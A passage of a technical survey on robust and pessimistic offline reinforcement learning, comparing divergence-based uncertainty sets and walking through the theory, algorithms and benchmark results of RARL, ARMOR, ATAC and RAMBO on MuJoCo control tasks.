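where P̂ is the nominal distribution and P the adversary's. The probability of failure can then rise to about 0.257, since 0.257 ln(0.257/0.1) + 0.743 ln(0.743/0.9) ≈ 0.1. The value falls to about 7.43. KL is not inherently harsher, because the two scales differ: a KL limit of about 0.044 would give the same value of 8 as the total variation limit. The general relation is that total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a KL limit of 0.1 never allows more than 0.22. Herremans and colleagues rely on this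 relation to bound how much performance their pessimistic model can cost in the original environment.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for the physical distance between states. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. If the success and failure states are 1 unit apart, a limit of 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability, and the value falls to 8. If they are half a unit apart, the adversary can move 0.2, and the value falls to 7. If they are 5 units apart, it can move only 0.02, and the value falls to 8.8. In general, if the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, an adversary with a Wasserstein limit of ρ can lower it by at most Lρ.

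Measuring a model's error by distance in state space suits a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo, where the total variation distance is 1 whether a prediction is slightly or badly wrong. But the designer has to decide how to weigh an error in a joint's angle against one in its velocity, and the worst case depends on that decision.

### The KL worst case as reweighting

The worst distribution within a KL limit has a simple form. The adversary wants to minimise the expected value Σ P(s′)V(s′) while keeping the divergence within ε. Following the method of Lagrange multipliers, put a price of 1/β on each unit of divergence and add a term that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

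$$\sum_{s'} P(s')V(s') + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{s'} P(s')\ln\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')} + \lambda\Big(\sum_{s'}P(s') - 1\Big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each P(s′) is zero:

$$V(s') + \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for P(s′) and collecting everything that does not depend on s′ into one constant gives

$$P(s') \propto \hat P(s')\, e^{-\beta V(s')}$$

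The adversary thus multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that shrinks as the outcome's value grows, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The divergence is zero at β = 0 and grows with β, so the adversary uses the β at which the divergence equals the limit. In the example, β is about 0.1135. Success then has weight 0.9 × e^(−1.135) ≈ 0.289 and failure keeps its weight of 0.1, so the probability of failure is 0.1/0.389 ≈ 0.257.

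Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* that the same form holds over many steps if V is the robust value, with a β that may differ between states and actions. Their sampling method based on this result has a simulator draw several possible next states at each step, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(−βV). Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the resulting transitions.

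The first test of the method used a grid where the agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff and sometimes slips sideways. The best policy for the nominal dynamics follows the cliff edge, while the policy trained with reweighting stays away from it, much like the exact robust solution. On a simulated running task, the agent trained with reweighting earned less reward than an ordinary agent in the unaltered environment but more when actions were disturbed. The agent trained with the simulator's own dynamics rather than a learned model, so these tests concern changes in the environment.

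### Outcomes that the nominal model rules out

Because the worst case under KL multiplies nominal probabilities, an outcome with probability zero keeps probability zero. No finite limit changes that, since giving such an outcome any probability at all makes the divergence infinite. The table repeats the example with smaller nominal chances of failure. The Wasserstein column assumes states half a unit apart, and every limit is 0.1:

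| Nominal chance of failure | Nominal value | Total variation | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 7.43 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 8.99 | 9.63 | 7.99 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

KL gives the most protection relative to total variation when the model already predicts some failures, and none when it predicts no failures. This last case, shown in the last row, is dangerous if the real environment contains failures. For example, a model fitted to data in which Hopper never fell may assign zero probability to falling, and a KL adversary then does not change the policy's value, however large its limit.

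Gaussian models have nearly the same problem, although they do not assign exactly zero probability to anything. If the value increases linearly with a predicted number, reweighting a Gaussian only lowers its mean, and a shift of m standard deviations gives a divergence of m²/2. A divergence limit of 0.1 therefore allows a shift of only 0.45 standard deviations. If the model predicts a narrow range and the truth lies ten standard deviations away, the adversary needs a limit of 50 to centre its prediction there. A model can make such confident mistakes wherever data are missing.

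Sampling further limits the adversary. If a failure has a nominal probability of 0.001, a batch of 20 imagined next states will contain no failure 98% of the time, and reweighting such a batch cannot add one.

Yet Herremans and colleagues chose KL because it forbids outcomes that the nominal model rules out. A total variation adversary can move 0.1 of probability to any state, such as one where a Hopper that was upright one time step earlier is lying on the floor. If the example also had a catastrophic state worth −100 that the nominal model rules out, the total variation worst case would fall from 8 to −2, while the KL worst case would stay at 7.43. Excluding that state makes sense if it is physically impossible, but not if it is only missing from the data. KL is therefore easier to defend when the concern is environment change around a well-trained model than when it is model error from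 a small dataset.

### From forces in a simulator to a learned model

The recursion requires a list of states, but Hopper's states are continuous. One solution is to train the adversary as a second player. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, or RARL (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), builds on the idea from control theory that a modelling error acts on a robot much like an extra force. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the foot that opposes the motion. A policy that can withstand well-chosen forces should therefore withstand many changes that nobody listed in advance.

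In RARL, the agent controls the robot's joints, and a second network, the adversary, pushes the robot. On Hopper the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot, and on HalfCheetah it pushes the torso and both feet. Both networks see the current state and act simultaneously, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The agent trains for several rounds against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the updated agent, and the cycle repeats. The designer sets the maximum force, which corresponds to the size of the uncertainty set. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and an adversary without a sensible limit can always stop the agent from achieving anything.

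Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), starting from different random points, and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without an adversary. On HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, the RARL policies earned a higher average reward even when nothing pushed the robot. They also report better performance when the robot's mass or the friction differed from training. Both results come from simulators that the experimenters controlled, so they are not evidence about errors in a learned model.

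RARL needs a simulator that lets the experimenter apply forces at chosen points or, in the stronger versions that Pinto and colleagues suggest, change friction or mass partway through a run. Neither a real robot nor a fixed dataset allows this. A learned model removes the requirement because its prediction is the output of a network. An algorithm can make the dynamics worse for the policy by changing the network's weights or passing its output through another network, without knowing which physical quantity might vary. It can also sample many next states from the same state and action, which Wang and colleagues' method requires and which is impossible on a physical robot. Rigter describes RAMBO as a new formulation of RARL in which the dynamics model replaces the adversary's policy. Herremans and colleagues do the same in online reinforcement learning.

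In RARL, the simulator computes the effect of each push, so the resulting motion always follows the simulator's physics. But an adversarial model can predict a next state that no force could produce, such as a torso that drops while the legs stay where they are. Only the limit on how far it can depart from the nominal model or the data prevents this, so how that distance is measured matters more in a learned model than in a simulator.

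## What solving the worst-case problem guarantees

When the aim is to protect against model error, the adversary should be limited to a set of models just large enough to include the real environment. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, worked out how large that set must be for a fixed dataset. They also proved a lower bound on the performance of the policy that does best against the worst model in the set.

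### The set of plausible models

The dataset contains n transitions from one environment, whose true dynamics are P\*. The learner starts with a class ℳ of candidate models, finds the one that makes the data most probable, P̂, and keeps every candidate that is close to it on the data:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal D} = \Big\{ P \in \mathcal{M} \;:\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot\,|\,s_i,a_i),\, P(\cdot\,|\,s_i,a_i)\big)^2 \le \xi \Big\}$$

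TV is the total variation distance. The learner then chooses the policy with the highest return under the worst model in this set:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}_{\mathcal D}} J(\pi, P)$$

The limit ξ is c₁ ln(c₂|ℳ|/δ)/n, where |ℳ| is the number of candidates, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Because ξ shrinks as n grows, the set gets smaller with more data, unlike a set defined by a fixed average budget. Suppose again that 1% of a million transitions are awkward landings, and that the numerator of ξ is 10, so ξ = 0.00001. If the adversary uses its whole budget on those landings, it can change the probability of a fall there by √(0.00001/0.01), or about 3 percentage points, so it can no longer make a fall certain.

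### Why the chosen policy is nearly as good as any covered one

The argument has four steps.

1. *The true dynamics are probably in the set.* This is easiest to see for a second version of the set, which Uehara and Sun also analyse and which keeps every model whose likelihood is close to the best. Take any wrong model and divide the probability it gives the data by the probability that P\* gives them. Averaged over all the datasets that P\* could produce, this ratio is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio therefore exceeds |ℳ|/δ with probability at most δ/|ℳ|. Adding this up over all |ℳ| candidates gives a total probability of at most δ that any of them beats the truth by that much. A limit of ln(|ℳ|/δ) on the gap in log-likelihood therefore keeps P\* in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.

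2. *The worst-case value is a lower bound.* Write V̂(π) for the return of π under the worst model in the set, and J(π) for its real return. If P\* is in the set, the minimum cannot exceed the value at P\*, so V̂(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy at once.

3. *Only the comparison policy's error matters.* For any other policy π†, the loss from using π̂ instead splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^\dagger) - \hat V(\pi^\dagger)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^\dagger) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

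The middle part is at most 0 because π̂ has the highest worst-case value, and the last part is at most 0 by step 2. If π† really earns 90 and has a worst-case value of 75, then π̂ has a worst-case value of at least 75, so it really earns at least 75.

4. *The set is small where there are data.* The true model and the worst model both lie within the limit of P̂, so their average squared distance from each other on the data is at most 4ξ. A version of the simulation lemma that averages over the states π† visits turns this distance into a limit on the first part of the sum, provided that the data cover those states.

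In ordinary planning, V̂ is the return under P̂ alone. The last part in step 3, the overestimate of the chosen policy's return, can then be large and positive, because the search favors policies whose returns P̂ overestimates. Pessimism removes this part and leaves the underestimate of π†'s return, which the search does not inflate.

### The coverage coefficient and the size of the bound

Together, the steps give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all comparison policies simultaneously, including policies with memory:

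$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c_3 \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2} \sqrt{C_{\pi^\dagger}\cdot\frac{L}{n}}\,, \qquad L = \ln\frac{c_2|\mathcal M|}{\delta}$$

The coverage coefficient C measures how much larger a candidate model's error can be along the path of π† than on the data:

$$C_{\pi^\dagger} = \sup_{P\in\mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi^\dagger}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P, P^*)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P, P^*)^2\big]}$$

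If π† collected the data, C is 1. With a finite number of states and no restriction on the models, C is the largest ratio of how often π† visits a state-action pair to how often the data contain it. If awkward landings make up 10% of the steps under π† but 1% of the data, C is at least 10. If the data contain no such landings, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

A restricted class of models can make C much smaller. Suppose the only unknown is the friction of Hopper's floor. A model with the wrong friction makes mistakes whenever the foot touches the ground, so data on slow hops also rule out models that mispredict fast ones. Uehara and Sun prove such results for several structured classes. In one, the next state is a linear function of known features plus noise, and the data only need to cover the combinations of features that π† uses. For a neural network, nobody can calculate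 C because its formula contains the true dynamics.

Earlier results for arbitrary model classes required the data to cover every policy. This theorem requires them to cover only one good policy, which is a large improvement. The numbers it gives are still poor. At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, while the largest possible return is 100. With c₂ and c₃ set to 1 and L = 10, which corresponds to about 1,100 candidate models and 95% confidence, the largest possible loss is:

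| Transitions | C = 1 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 3.2 | 10 |

With a million transitions, the size of D4RL's medium dataset for Hopper, the theorem guarantees nothing at C = 10. A class of 1,100 models is also tiny compared with a neural network's. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 3.2 million possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 2.2 million. This raises the bound for a million transitions and C = 1 to about 15,000. Counting settings probably exaggerates a network's effective complexity. Even so, the theorem explains which errors pessimism removes and what the data must contain, but clearly not why pessimistic methods work on benchmarks of this size.

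### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the class ℳ contains the true dynamics. This is false in the usual experiments, because MuJoCo is deterministic and the learned models are Gaussian. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) sketch a fix that widens the set by the error of the best model in the class and weakens the guarantee by a similar amount. They suspect that total variation distance is not enough to define this error, because a model can be close to the truth in total variation and still give an observed outcome almost no probability, which makes its log-likelihood extremely low. One alternative they suggest is to require the log-probabilities of the best model and the truth to be close for every possible transition, but Gaussian models of a deterministic simulator also fail that condition.

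The limit ξ must also be right. If it is too small, the set may exclude the true dynamics, and V̂ is then no longer a lower bound. If it is too large, V̂ is still a lower bound but a looser one. The possible loss grows like the square root of ξ, so a limit 100 times too large makes the possible loss ten times larger. The formula for ξ is little help in practice because it contains unspecified constants and the size of the class, so designers tune the degree of pessimism instead. Tuning normally requires trying policies in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

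The guarantee also assumes that the learner solves the maximin problem exactly. Uehara and Sun say that this step is not computationally efficient, and they propose a Bayesian alternative without a minimisation. It draws a new model from the posterior distribution before each policy update. The sampled models are similar where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the policy cannot keep exploiting one model's mistake. This method's guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over the prior distribution of environments, not for each one. RAMBO keeps the worst-case problem but solves it approximately, with alternating gradient updates to the policy and the model.

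Suppose the problem is solved only approximately, so that the search for the worst model always ends within e of the true minimum and the search for the best policy ends within e′ of the maximum. Repeating step 3 with these errors adds at most e + e′ to the loss. A search that stops 10 points above the true minimum can therefore lower the return by 10 points. Calculating e would require knowing the true minimum, which the search did not find.

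Finally, the data must cover a good policy. They always cover the policy that collected them, so the theorem at least limits how much worse π̂ can be than that policy. If every recorded policy hops slowly and the class of models is flexible, the theorem may guarantee nothing about fast hopping. The guarantee also does not extend to a changed environment, and collecting more data from the old environment makes this problem worse by shrinking the set of models around the old dynamics.

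### Relative pessimism

Maximising the worst-case return can replace a good policy with a worse one. Suppose a factory already runs a reference policy, and the data leave two models possible:

| Policy | Return under model A | Return under model B | Worst return | Worst advantage over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Cautious | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Refined | 85 | 32 | 32 | +2 |

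The cautious policy has the best worst-case return, but switching to it halves the factory's return if model A is correct. The refined policy is better than the reference policy under both models.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, ARMOR, maximises the quantity in the last column:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha} \big[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

J_M is the return under model M. The set ℳ_α contains every model whose loss on the data is within α of the lowest, where the loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a squared reward error. The learner must be able to query the reference policy in any state, but that policy need not be the one that collected the data.

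If the true model is in the set, the policy π̂ performs at least as well as the reference π_ref. The learner could return π_ref itself, which has an advantage of 0 under every model, so the best achievable worst-case advantage is at least 0. Because π̂ attains that best value, its advantage is at least 0 under every model in the set, including the true one, so J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref).

This proof doesn't assume coverage, only that α is large enough. If α is too large, the learner copies the reference more closely but does not perform worse than it. Without a reference, a set that is too large can make every policy look equally bad.

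Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the effect with five cells in a row. The agent starts in the middle. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost a reward of 1, but every recorded trajectory goes left, so a typical offline method learns to go left. If the reference policy goes right, a left-going learner falls furthest behind it under a model in which going right gives a high reward, and the learner can only keep up by going right too. The adversarial model is optimistic here because minimising the learner's advantage over the reference can mean raising the reference's return as well as lowering the learner's.

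ARMOR's bound against an arbitrary covered policy is much like Uehara and Sun's, except that it replaces √C for the comparison policy with the sum of √C for that policy and √C for the reference policy. If the reference policy goes far outside the data, ARMOR's policy is therefore still guaranteed to do no worse than the reference, but its guarantee against other covered policies is weaker.

A guarantee of being no worse than the reference is also weak if the reference is bad. Suppose the reference is the best policy under some model in the set, even the most optimistic one. No other policy beats it under that model, so none has a positive worst-case advantage over it, and ARMOR cannot certify any improvement. If a designer trains a policy in the nominal model without pessimism and passes it to ARMOR as the reference, the exact solution may be that same policy, even if it exploits the model's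 errors.

### From critic to dynamics model

ARMOR extends ATAC, a method with no dynamics model that Cheng, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In ATAC the adversary is the critic, which learns to rate the policy's actions below the recorded ones while roughly satisfying the consistency condition on the data. A weight β sets how much that condition counts. At β = 0 the policy imitates the data. In the idealised version with unlimited data, the learned policy is at least as good as the data-collecting policy for every β ≥ 0. ATAC cannot use another policy as its reference, because it compares the policy's actions only with recorded ones.

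Cheng and colleagues also ran a version of ATAC that maximises the worst-case return itself. It scored an average of 72.4 over the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, compared with 88.0 for the relative version. Nearly all of the difference comes from three datasets, mainly the medium-expert ones for Hopper (46.5 against 111.9) and HalfCheetah (39.7 against 94.8).

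ATAC's guarantee did not hold on the D4RL datasets recorded from people operating a simulated robot hand. On the task of moving a ball to a target, the recorded behaviour scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. Other offline methods failed there too. The proof assumes enough data and a policy network that can reproduce the recorded behaviour, and at least one of these assumptions probably fails for such recordings.

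### ARMOR's experiments

In practice, ARMOR trains one dynamics model and two critics. The critics learn to rate the policy below the reference. The model learns to fit the data and to make predictions that agree with the critics, which makes the model pessimistic too. The policy learns a thousand times more slowly than the adversary, so that the adversary stays close to the worst case for the current policy. Rollouts last as long as a full episode, whereas MBPO's never exceed 15 steps on Hopper.

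On D4RL, Bhardwaj and colleagues used an imitation of the recorded behaviour as the reference. They took the scores for ATAC and RAMBO from those methods' own papers. The averages over the nine datasets are:

| Method | What is adversarial | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | critics | 88.0 |
| ARMOR | critics and dynamics model | 87.6 |
| ARMOR with an ordinary dynamics model | critics | 84.7 |
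| RAMBO | dynamics model | 83.7 |

ARMOR did better than RAMBO on the medium-expert data for Walker2d (112.2 against 68.3) and worse on the medium data for HalfCheetah (54.2 against 77.6). Removing the adversarial part of the model's training (third row) lowered the average score by only 2.9 points, and over 80% of that loss came from the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d. On the Hopper one, the score fell from 97.1 to 82.7, with a standard deviation of 23.1 between runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the adversarial critics still supply enough pessimism. These experiments therefore support relative pessimism much more strongly than they support an adversarial dynamics model.

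A separate experiment tested the comparison with a reference policy trained to imitate expert data. In each run, ARMOR learned from one of 14 lower-quality datasets, six for the walking and running robots and eight for the robot hand. Its policy was no worse than the reference on all 14 and clearly better on five. "No worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is more likely when results are noisy. Still, on 12 of the 14 datasets the reference was better than the policy ARMOR had learned without it. In three of the robot-hand tasks, ARMOR scored between −0.1 and 6.3 without the reference and improved significantly with it.

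When the reference policy had random weights, ARMOR usually improved on it but remained far below its normal results. On the medium datasets, its best scores across ten settings of the pessimism weight were 40.8 for Hopper, 23.6 for Walker2d and 1.2 for HalfCheetah, compared with 101.4, 90.7 and 54.2 when the reference was a policy trained to imitate the data.

The results also depend on how training starts, whereas an exact solution would not. In the 14-dataset test, the learner's action was the reference's action plus a learned correction. When the learner started as an approximate copy of the reference, fitted on the poorer dataset, it performed much worse than the reference on some tasks. Using the correction method in the ordinary D4RL comparison lowered the average score from 87.6 to 66.9. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who ran these tests, warn that the guarantee fails if the adversary is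 too weak, meaning it is far from solving the inner minimisation.

### Guarantees for a changed environment

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning handles changes in the environment by planning against the worst model in a set centred on an estimated nominal model. The designer fixes the set's radius σ, so more data makes the centre more accurate but does not shrink the set. The theorems bound how far the learned policy's worst-case return over the set falls below the best worst-case return that any policy can achieve. If the later environment lies outside the set, the theorems do not guarantee the policy's return there.

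Many of these results assume that the learner can sample next states from any state and action it chooses. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make this assumption for tasks with S states, A actions and H steps. With a total variation limit, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best worst-case return is at most proportional to SAH⁵/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning needs SAH⁴/ε², so robustness requires at most one extra factor of H.

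The theorem includes explicit constants, so the number of samples it requires can be calculated. For a grid with 100 states, four actions, 100 steps, an error of 10 out of 100 and 95% confidence, it requires about eight trillion samples, spread evenly over every state, action and time step.

Online results drop that requirement. The agent practises only in the training environment, and the theorems bound its robust regret, the sum over K attempts of the gap between the best worst-case return and the current policy's worst-case return. The worst-case environment may lead to states that the agent never reaches in training. In *ORVIT*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang avoid this problem with KL and chi-squared limits, which exclude any outcome that is impossible in the training environment. (Chi-squared divergence sums the squared changes in probability, each divided by the nominal probability.) Their algorithm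 plans against the worst model in the set, then adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions so that the agent explores them.

For chi-squared sets, regret grows no faster than √(H⁴(1 + σ)SAK), ignoring logarithms, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better. The number of samples needed for an error of ε is then proportional to (1 + σ)SAH⁵/ε². At σ = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 1/1,700 of Xu and colleagues' bound, even though the online agent has less freedom to choose its data.

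The KL result is much weaker. Its sample bound contains a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for a five-step task, and the bound also grows as the probability of the rarest possible transition shrinks. Ghosh and colleagues attribute both factors to the real difficulty of the problem, but their lower bound contains only the dependence on the rarest transition. One of Xu and colleagues' KL bounds also avoids the exponential, but it depends more strongly on the rarest transition. These proofs therefore leave open whether an online learner needs exponentially many samples.

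All of these bounds depend on the number of states, so they do not apply to Hopper. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) replace the number of states with a measure of how many distinct errors the critic's function class can make. Their bound does not assume data coverage, but it does require that applying the worst-case update to any function in the class produces another function in the class. A second function class must be able to represent the solution of the inner minimisation. Total variation sets need one more assumption, because without it the number of samples needed can grow exponentially.

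The experiments in this line of work are small. The ORVIT experiments use a gambling problem with 20 states and a four-by-four grid of ice, and they measure performance under the same uncertainty sets the algorithm trained for. In these experiments, ORVIT had lower robust regret than an ordinary exploration algorithm and an earlier robust algorithm.

For the robots in MuJoCo, the choice of distance is a more basic obstacle than the number of samples. Because the simulator is deterministic, a change in friction moves the next state to a point that has zero probability under the nominal dynamics, so no finite KL or chi-squared limit includes the altered robot. A Wasserstein limit would include it, but Xu and colleagues' bound for Wasserstein sets applies only when there are finitely many states and samples from all of them.

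## Training the dynamics model to lower the policy's value

Rigter and colleagues designed RAMBO to approximate, with gradient descent, Uehara and Sun's search for the worst model. It trains the dynamics model both to predict the recorded transitions accurately and to give the current policy a low value. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call RAMBO the most popular practical method of this kind.

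### The model gradient

In RARL, a second policy pushes the robot. RAMBO treats the dynamics model as the second policy, whose "action" is the next state and reward, (s′, r). Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's weights to raise its return, can therefore adjust the model's weights to lower the agent's return.

Let φ be the model's weights and T_φ(s′, r | s, a) the probability it gives to each outcome. The value of a state in the model is

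$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,s) \sum_{s',r} T_\phi(s',r\,|\,s,a)\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

A small change in φ affects this value in two ways. It changes the probabilities of the immediate outcomes, and it changes V(s′), the value of whatever state comes next. The second effect is the first one again, a step later and discounted by γ, so substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives a sum over all future steps. The identity ∇T = T ∇ ln T then turns that sum into an average:

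$$\nabla_\phi V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r + \gamma V(s'))\,\nabla_\phi \ln T_\phi(s',r\,|\,s,a)\,\big]$$

The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with later visits discounted, and over outcomes sampled from the model. An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient from imagined transitions alone.

Estimates from this formula are very noisy. Suppose that after some action the model predicts a clean landing with probability 0.9 and a stumble with probability 0.1, and that r + γV(s′) is 300 for the landing and 290 for the stumble. Both values are positive, so each gradient descent step makes the sampled outcome less likely, even when it is the stumble. The steps point in the right direction only on average.

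RAMBO reduces the noise by subtracting a baseline, the average value Q(s, a) of the state and action:

$$\nabla_\phi V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))\,\nabla_\phi \ln T_\phi(s',r\,|\,s,a)\,\big]$$

The subtraction leaves the average unchanged. Q(s, a) is the same for every outcome, and the outcome probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. In the example Q is 299. The last two columns give the sampled gradient with respect to the log-odds of a stumble:

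| Outcome | Probability | r + γV(s′) | Minus baseline | Gradient without baseline | Gradient with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean landing | 0.9 | 300 | +1 | −30 | −0.1 |
| Stumble | 0.1 | 290 | −9 | +261 | −8.1 |

The gradient estimate averages −0.9 with or without the baseline, but the baseline cuts its standard deviation from 87 to 2.4, and a step on either sample then makes the stumble more likely. One descent step of size 1 along the average gradient raises the probability of a stumble from 10% to about 21% and lowers Q from 299 to 297.9. In general, the update makes a transition more likely if its outcome is worse than the model's average for that state and action. RAMBO's networks output Gaussians rather than lists of outcomes, so the update mostly moves the predicted mean towards next states of lower value.

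### From the theorem to a loss function

Used alone, the model gradient would let the model predict anything that hurts the policy. Uehara and Sun's constrained minimum prevents this with the hard limit ξ on the average squared distance from the maximum likelihood model. Rigter and colleagues begin by turning that limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_\phi\ V_\phi + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T, T_\phi)^2\big] - \xi\Big)$$

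The exact solution to this expression never exceeds the constrained minimum, so it is still a pessimistic estimate. It may be lower than that minimum because the policy's value is not a convex function of the neural network model's weights. If it is lower, the bound on the policy's loss is looser.

RAMBO fixes the multiplier by hand instead of optimising it, and moves it to the value term, which gives the objective λV + E[TV²]. A small λ now restricts the adversary tightly, and λ = 0 removes it. But a fixed λ does not fix the size of the uncertainty set. Suppose an action has a nominal value of 9, and the adversary can shift a probability x from a success worth 10 to a failure worth 0. With λ = 0.02, the minimum of 0.02(9 − 10x) + x² is at x = 0.1, a squared distance of 0.01. If the failure is worth −10 instead of 0, the minimum moves to x = 0.2 and the squared distance to 0.04. A hard limit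 of 0.01 on the squared distance would have given x = 0.1 in both cases. The effective set therefore changes with the policy and the critic. The lower bound on the real return requires this set to contain the true dynamics, and nobody knows whether it does.

RAMBO then replaces the total variation distance with the ordinary likelihood loss on the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = \lambda V_\phi - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\ln T_\phi(s',r\,|\,s,a)\big]$$

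This change alone might not weaken the guarantee much, since Uehara and Sun state the same guarantee for a hard limit on log-likelihood. However, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that two lemmas in the proof of that version are incorrect. They prove a bound for a set defined by KL divergence, assuming the set contains the true dynamics. This bound shrinks more slowly with data, so halving it takes roughly 16 times as many transitions instead of four times as many.

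The exact gradient also requires the policy's value in the current model, but RAMBO uses the critic from soft actor-critic instead. The critic is trained on half real and half imagined transitions, some of which come from earlier versions of the model. Its estimates therefore match neither the current model nor the real environment, and the gradient may not point towards the worst case. If the critic underestimates the value of a harmless state, the model learns to predict that state.

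RAMBO's alternating updates do not solve the inner minimisation for each policy. Chen and colleagues object that the updates treat the policy and the model as symmetric players. In the maximin problem, the policy moves first and the worst model depends on it, but RAMBO's policy update ignores how the model would respond. They add that the updates are not guaranteed to converge. Even if they converge, the model may be far from the worst case. So although the theorem supports RAMBO's original objective, no proof covers the policy that RAMBO returns.

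### The training loop

RAMBO runs as follows on the MuJoCo datasets:

1. Rescale the recorded states so that each number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fit seven networks by maximum likelihood and keep the five that predict 1,000 held-out transitions best.
2. Train the initial policy to imitate the recorded behaviour.
3. Run the current policy for k steps from recorded states, using one randomly chosen network for each rollout. Store the imagined transitions and discard old ones.
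4. Update the policy and critic 1,000 times, on batches that are half real and half imagined.
5. Update all five networks 1,000 times with the loss above. Each update uses 256 recorded transitions for the likelihood term and 256 newly imagined ones for the adversarial term.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 2,000 iterations.

Removing the imitation in step 2 lowers the total score over the 12 MuJoCo datasets only slightly, from 826.2 to 812.4. Step 5 changes the nominal model itself, so after the first iteration the policy trains only in the adversarial version.

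In step 5, RAMBO also rescales the baseline-corrected values in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This lets one λ work for tasks with very different rewards. It also keeps the push towards low values from weakening when the differences in value become small.

### Accurate on the data, pessimistic elsewhere

The two terms of the loss act on different transitions. The likelihood term corrects predictions only for recorded states and actions, and the adversarial term lowers them wherever the policy goes. A simplified calculation shows the balance. Take one predicted number with true outcome y, hold the model's standard deviation σ fixed, and suppose that value rises steadily with this number. Let d be the share of recorded transitions that involve a given state and action, and p the share of imagined ones. The likelihood term's gradient with respect to the predicted mean μ is d(μ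 − y)/σ², and the rescaled adversarial term's is λp/σ. They cancel when

$$\mu = y - \lambda\,\sigma\,\frac{p}{d}$$

The adversary therefore shifts the prediction by λp/d standard deviations. On the benchmarks, Rigter and colleagues used λ = 0.0003. If the policy takes an action as often as it appears in the data, the prediction for that action shifts by 0.0003 standard deviations, which is negligible. If the policy takes the action 1,000 times as often, the prediction shifts by 0.3 standard deviations. If the action is absent from the data, d is 0 and the two gradients never cancel, so the prediction keeps getting worse as long as training continues. In a real network, though, the same weights produce all the predictions, so fitting the data also limits the shift for unrecorded actions that are similar to recorded ones.

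Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect in a task where the state and action are single numbers and the reward equals the state. Actions can range from −1 to 1, but the dataset contains only those between −0.3 and 0.3, of which 0.3 is the best. An ordinary model predicted that actions near 1 would be even better, and the policy trained in it chose them. After 15 iterations of RAMBO, the model still fitted the data but predicted low states for actions outside the recorded range, and the policy chose about 0.3. This demonstration used λ = 0.03, 100 times the benchmark value, but the benchmark runs were over 100 times longer, so the total adversarial effect on predictions for unrecorded actions may have been similar.

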